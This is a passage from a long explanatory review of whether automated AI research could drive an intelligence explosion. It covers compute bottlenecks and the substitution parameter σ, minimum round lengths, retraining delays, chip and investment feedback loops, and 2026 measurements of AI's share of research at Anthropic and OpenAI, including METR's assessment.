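The condition for acceleration also depends on σ. If σ is below 1, more AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, while improvements keep getting harder to find, so progress slows however high r is. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling on effort, but r multiplied by labour's share of the weight must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill assumed this value of σ and gave compute two-thirds of the weight, so they calculated that fixed experiment compute would cut r to a third. The condition remains r > 1 only if σ is above 1.

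### Two answers from the same laboratories

A figure from factories may not fit AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on AI laboratories instead. They used yearly figures for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, which gave them 27 observations.

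Their method relies on prices. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use it in place of people will buy much more of it per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the amount. So σ is roughly the percentage rise in computing per employee when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing.

The estimate of σ was 2.58 when research computing was measured in the ordinary way, as the number of calculations, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. It was −0.10 when research computing was measured as the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more of these large experiments.

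An invented example shows how the same purchases can give such different values of σ. Suppose wages and staff numbers stay the same, the price of computing halves, and a laboratory buys six times as much for research. This is a strong response to the lower price, and σ comes to about 2.6.

Now suppose that training a frontier model also takes ten times as much computation as before. An experiment at that scale costs five times as much, and the laboratory can run only 60% as many. Its spending on experiments has tripled because it cut their number fairly little despite the much higher price. Measured this way, σ is only about 0.3.

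Whitfill and Wu do not settle which measure is right. The ordinary measure has better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely.

Research computing is the weakest part of the data. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every laboratory in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, although it is one of the two inputs they were comparing. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that would make it nine to one instead of one to three. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if it was the same every year, but it could if the ratio changed over time.

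The finding of strong substitutes is also fragile. Calculating the price of computing differently lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. With data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49. The estimate based on frontier-scale experiments stayed close to or below zero in every check.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

The two measures differ in whether they assume that useful experiments must get bigger as frontier models do. Davidson argues that they don't have to. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many experimental models of a given ability on the same chips. If the same improvement also doubles the number of AI researchers, both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

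A sceptic can reply that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. A fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of these, however much algorithms improve, because better algorithms make the experiments and the frontier models more powerful at the same rate.

One of Davidson's two answers is that researchers may be able to predict what will work at full scale from ever smaller experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

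The other answer is that, if the sceptic were right, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the decade to 2025. Davidson sees no sign of a slowdown. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single laboratory could have run as many such experiments as before if its research budget grew in step with its training runs.

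Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research could improve these methods. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. Small experiments would have understated the Transformer's value, for example.

Choosing experiments better can also save computation, as Claude Opus 5.5 showed in TasteVal. However, those experiments ran on a single chip, so they provide little evidence about whether the improvements would work in a frontier model.

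### Objections to a low ceiling

Davidson also doubts that estimates of σ from manufacturing are very informative about automated research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. Automation could raise the ratio of research labour to compute by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.

The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times, slightly more than the 5.7 times that would be the maximum from unlimited labour if σ were 0.71.

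Estimates over longer periods tend to find a higher σ, possibly because companies need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. That can take people years, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model. In principle, AI could replace experiments with thought by working through a neural network's calculations itself, an example Davidson credits to Ryan Greenblatt. The ceiling therefore isn't absolute, although this method would be hopelessly impractical.

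Economic estimates of σ imply that unlimited labour could make AI progress between about 2 and 100 times as fast. Davidson discussed with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour. They could run smaller experiments, design each one better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. After these discussions, he finds a limit below 10 times implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. This range rests on his judgement of which limits are believable, not on measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could defend a low limit.

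Greenblatt has objected that the formula gives absurd results when applied to the history of AI. The formula gives labour and compute the same role, so it implies that a shortage of labour would make extra compute nearly useless. By his rough figures, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, while labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

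Suppose labour grew 3,000-fold, and that labour and compute were equally important at the start. With σ at 0.71, research effort would by now have reached 96 per cent of the maximum possible with that much labour and unlimited compute. Doubling compute again would raise research effort by only about 1 per cent. Yet AI companies pay enormous sums for more chips, and their researchers still ask for more.

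Davidson found this convincing against the version of the formula that uses raw compute. It is weaker against the version that uses near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has not grown nearly as much.

Greenblatt offered a thought experiment against that version, in which a company has all of OpenAI's computing power, but its researchers think a tenth as fast and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt would expect this company to progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. If so, it would be odd for the benefit of better and faster researchers to stop at exactly the level of today's staff.

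A sceptic could answer that experiments already constrain today's laboratories, whereas the slow researchers would have more chips than they could use. Moving from the slow company to OpenAI could then help much more than moving beyond OpenAI. Greenblatt's argument makes a very low ceiling look unlikely, but it doesn't establish whether the ceiling is 20 times or 1,000 times.

Davidson gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, even allowing for limited experiments. That would be five years of progress at the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimated. He expected a shortage of experiments to matter little early in the acceleration and possibly a great deal later. The table above only partly supports this. With 100 times as much labour, a σ of 0.83 gives 6 times the effort and a σ of 1 gives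 10 times. With 1,000 times as much labour, a σ of 1 already gives three times as much effort as a σ of 0.83.

### How to find out

Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments on AI research itself. A company or funder would give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how many improvements each group found. Random budgets matter because the best researchers usually get the most chips, so it is hard to tell from ordinary records whether the people or the chips produced the results.

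Varying only the budgets would show how much compute matters, but not how well labour can replace it. Testing that would also require giving some groups more researchers, to see whether the extra people still help when compute is scarce. This would be much easier to arrange with AI agents than with people.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, compute is less of a bottleneck. The most informative version of this test would require a frontier-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford. Cheaper evidence could come from checking whether past advances came mainly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they worked. Cunningham and colleagues would also like AI companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area of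 research, and how this changes over time.

### Why the rounds have to shrink

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips needs time to find an improvement, build it into a new AI system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. The equations behind r leave it out and treat improvement as continuous, as though every gain immediately helped produce the next.

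That is a reasonable approximation when rounds are short. If a microphone is 30 metres from the speaker it feeds, the noise builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners often don't notice. But a round of AI research can take months.

Ord proved that when improvement comes in rounds, ability reaches infinity at a definite date only if it meets two conditions:

- **The lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total.** Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve fitting infinitely many steps into a limited time.
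- **The gains add up to an infinite total.** Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

Solomonoff's speed explosion faces both limits. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years.

The total time can grow without limit even if each round is shorter than the last. This would happen if the rounds took 2 years, then 1, then two-thirds of a year, then half a year, and so on. The first ten rounds would take nearly 6 years and the first thousand about 15. If the first round still took 2 years, but the second took a quarter as long as the first, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into about 3.3 years.

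If every round of improvement takes the same time, larger gains per round can't make an AI's ability infinite in a finite time. Suppose each round takes a year, and ability doubles once in the first round, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. After ten years it has doubled 1,023 times, and the average time per doubling has fallen from a year in the first round to less than a day in the tenth. Ability is still finite, and will be after any number of years. If rounds shorten fast enough, ability reaches infinity in a finite time even when every round adds the same small amount.

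An r above 1 always leads to infinity at a definite date in the continuous equation, but it never does if rounds have a minimum length. Growth can still be faster than exponential for as long as the gains per round keep increasing.

### A fast exponential instead of an infinite one

Since ability would not really become infinite, Ord's result is most useful for showing what could end the acceleration. Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and each later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast, but their speed then rises 16-fold every year.

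Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. Some loops might take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that connects it to its tools. But that software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out unless the model also improved. Better ways to do pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of data, take months to bring benefits, and new ways to manufacture chips can take decades.

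If each round improves AI by the same proportion, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

0. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at roughly a constant rate.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
3. AI approaches some upper limit, and growth slows to a halt.

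If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, progress in the second phase would be linear.

These limits don't rule out a fast take-off. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would take a year. A minimum round length could even make progress more like a series of jumps. If a laboratory could release a new model only every three months but discovered improvements faster and faster, the gap between successive models would grow.

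The theorem also makes an explosion harder to recognise in advance. If monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, it would clearly be accelerating, but whether it was heading for infinity would depend on how far the rounds could shrink later. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

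### Three months to train a model

Training is probably the slowest part of a round that uses existing chips. Chan and colleagues say that frontier training runs can take three months or more. If research went ten times as fast as it does today, a laboratory would discover two and a half years' worth of improvements while waiting three months for a model, and many of them would have to wait for the next model.

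Davidson examined this problem in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He assumed that the pace of research doubles after about five doublings of software efficiency. To double the pace of the whole loop, the laboratory must also halve the training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one. The pace therefore doubles every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

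Retraining slows progress more if progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, then with retraining it would take two doublings of efficiency to double the pace.

That calculation assumes training runs get shorter as research speeds up. Davidson also used spreadsheets to model a laboratory that automates all its research while training still takes 100 days. The laboratory uses half its compute to find better algorithms and half to continually retrain its AI. The table shows the time from full automation until efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

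| Doublings of efficiency that double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long when the first run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long when it lasts 30 days. The delay is therefore largest if full automation comes suddenly, before laboratories have a reason to shorten their training runs. If AI takes over research gradually, laboratories will probably have shortened their runs before full automation arrives.

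Neither of Davidson's calculations includes a minimum round length, so the dates at which efficiency becomes infinite should not be taken literally. If rounds had a minimum length, the acceleration would at some point give way to the fast exponential growth that Ord describes. Davidson also warns that the slowdown would be much greater if laboratories could not shorten training by spreading it over enough chips.

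Laboratories have several ways to reduce the delay:

- **Shorter runs.** At ten times today's pace, a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would take only about five weeks. A laboratory could wait those five weeks, train for one month instead of three, and get an equally good model about three weeks sooner.
- **Continued training.** Instead of starting again, the laboratory can keep training the model it has. This avoids throwing away earlier work, but may not suit improvements that change the model's basic design.
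- **Improvements without retraining.** Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can make an existing model more useful, and more efficient ways of running it provide more AI researchers almost immediately.

Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go, and that they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back automated research. Davidson thought an explosion was unlikely to finish within ten months if the first fully automated researcher took three months to train. He considered it much more plausible if training runs already took a month or less, or if laboratories could get large gains without retraining.

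## Feedback through chips, factories and investment

Most calculations of a software intelligence explosion hold the stock of chips fixed, to estimate what better software could do alone. In practice the stock keeps growing, and AI could make it grow faster by helping to design better chips, helping to make more of them, or earning the money that pays for them.

### From better software to new factories

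In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. AI can improve software, improve chip technology so that each chip does more, or help to produce more chips. AI labour could speed up the thinking in all three, but each loop also includes a physical step, and some of those steps take much longer than others.

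| Loop | Work that AI could speed up | Physical step that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Finding, coding and testing new methods | Running experiments and training the next model, which takes weeks or months |
| Better chips | Designing circuits, simulating them and checking for errors | Manufacturing the new chips and installing them, which takes many months |
| More chips | Planning factories, adjusting equipment and tracing faults | Building factories, machines and power supplies, which takes years |

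Suppose a new chip takes 12 months to design and another 9 to manufacture and install. AI that designed the chip instantly would shorten the cycle from 21 months to 9, but better AI designers could not shorten it further.

If AI took over all research tomorrow, nearly all the chips delivered over the next few months would be ones that people had already designed, made in existing factories. A software explosion would therefore get little help from the other two loops if it lasted less than a year, but could get a lot if it lasted five years.

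The chip-technology loop is slow, but its returns to research look unusually good. The number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's law has risen 18-fold since the 1970s, which is a little over four doublings. Over roughly the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Dividing the transistor doublings by the researcher doublings gives an r of about 5, far above most estimates for software. But this estimate includes only researchers, not the rising cost of chip factories. Transistors also cannot keep shrinking forever, so future returns may be lower. Ord notes that Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law.

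More chips could also make better software more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If compute then doubles to 200, ability quadruples to 40,000, because the usable efficiency also doubles, from 100 to 200.

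Real algorithms are probably much less extreme, though the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern may exist partly because researchers expected computers to keep growing and looked for methods suited to larger ones. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods.

### Earning the money for more chips

AI could also speed up its own progress without doing any research. A developer earns more from a more capable model, spends the money on chips, and uses them to train a still more capable model. This could happen even if the AI only worked for customers and the training methods stayed the same.

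Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration by itself. Leaving data aside, it does so if the product of two numbers is more than 1. The first is the percentage by which ability rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent, and the second is the percentage by which income rises when ability rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose the first number is 0.5 and the second is 2.4, so their product is 1.2. Doubling compute then raises income about 2.3-fold. If the developer always spends the same share of its income on chips and chip prices don't change, each doubling of compute takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If the second number is 1.6 instead, the product is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

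In this model, the money loop can accelerate progress without AI doing AI research. Whether that acceleration requires recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Earning money for chips could count if the term covers any feedback from AI's abilities to better AI, but not if it means only AI designing its successor.

It is much harder to see how the money loop could produce a fast take-off. If the first doubling of compute takes nine months and the product is 1.2, a thousandfold increase takes about 4.3 years, compared with 7.5 years at a steady pace. The tenth doubling would have to happen in about 2.6 months, and in that time factories would have to make as many chips as already existed, or the equivalent in more powerful ones. A single company can grow that quickly through a one-off purchase, by outbidding others for chips, but the world as a whole can add compute only by manufacturing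 more of them.

Income also cannot grow much faster than the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, in less than nine years. Its revenue could keep tripling after that only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

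There is little sign of that so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. AI companies have still expanded because investors provide most of their money. Chip purchases can therefore grow faster than AI's earnings, but they could also fall quickly if investors lost confidence.

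### Two weak loops that accelerate together

The software, chip and money loops could each be too weak to keep accelerating alone but strong enough to do so together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this with a network of research sectors in which progress in one speeds up research in the others. The paper calls growth "explosive" when it is faster than exponential, even if the current growth rate is low.

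A simple example has two sectors, software and hardware. Each has an own effect of 0.6 and a cross effect of 0.5. The own effect says that when a sector's technology doubles, its rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.6. The cross effect says that when the other sector's technology doubles, the rate rises by a factor of 2^0.5. For software, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Software doubles, which multiplies its rate of improvement by about 1.52. It would have to improve twice as fast to keep growing by the same percentage, so its percentage growth slows to 76 per cent of what it was.
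2. Hardware also doubles, which multiplies software's rate of improvement by a further 1.41.
3. Software now improves about 2.14 times as fast as at the start. That is slightly more than twice, so its percentage growth is 7 per cent higher than before.

The same is true of hardware. The combined strength is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about 7.5 years when both sectors improve together and about 47 years when only one does.

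The effects have to run in both directions. When the cross effects are unequal, the combined strength in this example is 0.6 plus the square root of their product. If hardware's effect on software stays at 0.5 but software's effect on hardware is only 0.2, the combined strength is about 0.92 and growth slows down. If software had no effect on hardware, the combined strength would be only 0.6, however much hardware improved software. For larger networks, the combined strength is the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects.

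In the equations, each gain helps the other sector immediately. If a better chip takes a year to reach the laboratory, the loop can still accelerate, but Ord's limit on the length of each round applies.

In the full model, higher output also pays for more research and more computing power, which adds the money loop for the whole economy. The result depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly returns to research diminish, and how many tasks AI takes over. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, summarise the main results:

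- If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive when that share passes 13 per cent.
- Automating 8 per cent of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.
- Automating a task in hardware research does several times as much to make growth explosive as automating one in producing goods and services, because returns have diminished unusually slowly in hardware.

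In a separate simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, modelled output reaches infinity within six years.

The 13 per cent threshold is so low partly because the model sets σ between tasks at 1, so the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, instantly automating 13 per cent of the work would make production at most 15 per cent faster. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but the outcome then depends on the speed of automation as well as on passing 13 per cent.

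Crossing the threshold would not make a take-off sudden either. Davidson and colleagues say that close to the threshold, growth could take many decades to run away. The six-year result comes from a case well beyond the threshold and leaves out the bottlenecks.

### Broad automation instead of automated research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will raise economic growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, rather than by automating research. They were responding to AI leaders such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who have emphasised what AI could do for research.

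One of their reasons is that, as *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises it, research and development has historically contributed only about 20 per cent of the growth in labour productivity. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, research supplies 0.4 percentage points of that. If AI made research contribute ten times as much and nothing else changed, growth would rise to 5.6 per cent. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but the economy would still take almost 13 years to double.

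AI that could do most jobs would have a more direct effect. Companies could add labour by buying chips and robots, then use the extra output to buy more of both. In a review of economic research on advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. They conclude that automating research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it.

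Erdil takes a similar view of what is likely. He and Tamay Besiroglu consider an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to eventually double every year or two, according to Metacast's description of a 2025 interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

The historical argument is weaker evidence about AI ability than about the economy. Human researchers produced that 20 per cent, and their numbers grew slowly, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold. AI could also become far more capable well before most businesses used it. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one of its authors accepted that AI would eventually match or surpass people at essentially every task, but said this did not contradict the claim about where most of the value would come from. Someone could therefore agree with Erdil and Barnett about economic value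 and still expect a software intelligence explosion.

Their argument does give reason to doubt that an economic explosion would soon follow a software one. Better algorithms cannot build houses or factories without machines and materials. Davidson and colleagues also need some automation outside software to get their six-year result, so the two sides agree that physical investment matters. They differ mainly on how much automated research would speed up that investment.

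### How fast the supply of chips is growing

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. Growth may have slowed since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrives in large numbers. If sales keep doubling every nine months, the computing power sold each quarter would be only about 26 per cent higher at the end of a three-month software take-off than at the start.

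Better chips and more chips both contribute to this growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed chips called TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip must have been about 1.2 times as powerful. Volume contributed more than better technology that quarter, although a single quarter is weak evidence of the long-run trend.

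An AI processor needs fast memory, advanced packaging that joins the two, and a data centre with enough electricity. These inputs are complements, so doubling processor output achieves little if memory production or packaging capacity stays the same, or if new data centres have to wait for a grid connection.

Money may also become harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep up the pace. Fast enough growth in AI earnings could close the gap and make the money loop less dependent on investors.

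Local opposition is another limit. It led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Better AI could ease some technical shortages, for example by designing chips that need less memory or electricity. But it would probably do less to shorten disputes over where to build, and a chip factory would still take years to build unless AI and robots also transformed construction.

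## What AI companies have measured

During 2026, AI companies began to publish detailed figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures measure four different things:

- **Share of code:** how much of a company's new code AI writes.
- **Share of unsupervised work:** how much research work AI completes without close supervision.
- **Output per researcher:** how much more each person gets done with AI than without it.
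- **Pace of progress:** how fast the laboratory's models improve.

A large change in the first can mean a small change in the last. Suppose coding takes up 30 per cent of researchers' time, and AI instantly writes 80 per cent of the code. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. AI saves 24 of every 100 hours of work, so each researcher gets about 1.3 times as much done.
2. Research also needs computing power, which has not changed. If labour has a third of the weight and compute two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, research effort rises by the cube root of 1.3, or about 10 per cent.
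3. If λ is 1, progress also speeds up by about 10 per cent. If λ is lower, it speeds up by less.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reported that, as of May, Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

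The 80 per cent figure covers lines of code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It probably understates AI's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have said 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a company-wide range of 70 to 90 per cent. Because the definitions differ, comparing these figures doesn't show how much the share rose between January and May.

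None of them measures how valuable the code is. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably not have had anyone spend four years on it, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of planned work.

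More code also requires more review. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change.

### Work without close supervision

Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 Anthropic publication by Favaro and Wright that Chan and colleagues cite. This share is a better measure of automation than the share of code written by AI, because someone who has to guide an AI through a task is still spending time on it.

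If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and AI did that work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be smaller if AI mostly takes over short tasks, or larger if it also helps a lot with the other 74 per cent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measured how long agents run. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each), or about 25 hours of agent time, for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

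eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. If an agent spends six hours on an approach that fails, those six hours still count toward the total.

OpenAI also reported that its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, while those in the top tenth used more than $7,000. Willison (2026) read the company's chart as showing the median rising from about $150 in July to $600 in late August, and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

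These agents still needed a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether they had succeeded at each task. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

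### Output per researcher

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra low-value work. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

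People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

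Cunningham and colleagues note that in METR's most recent productivity survey, from May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. This is well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic, but the people and AI models were different.

METR also runs controlled trials that randomly decide whether a software developer may use AI on each task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that recent models speed developers up. But these trials have become less reliable because some developers no longer want to do certain tasks without AI. If they keep those tasks out of the trial, it misses the work where AI helps most, and the measured speedup will be too small.

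The first of these trials, which METR published in July 2025, had found the opposite. Sixteen experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. They had expected to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20 per cent. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated theirs by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, since nobody has tested them this way.

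OpenAI measured activity more directly, by counting experiments per active experimenter. That number reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so AI may not be the main cause of the increase.

Even an accurate measure of output per researcher would not measure the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about a 40-fold gain in productivity, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research expects that a 40-fold speed-up in labour would much more than double progress.

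If output and the speed of progress are related by a simple power law that fits Redwood Research's guess, a fourfold gain in output would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. The gains in METR's survey would make it about 1.2 to 1.35 times as fast.

### Has progress sped up?

The best evidence on the pace of progress at a single laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, which took no payment, spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

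METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

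When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration would not be real, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this means that without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

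A doubling in pace does not by itself show that AI is speeding up research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on the original index also began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, long before AI did much research. Likely causes include the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so its estimate describes a further acceleration.

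Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions, and says that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations.

The size of the speed-up matters partly because Anthropic has a formal threshold for it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if its models improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR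 calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

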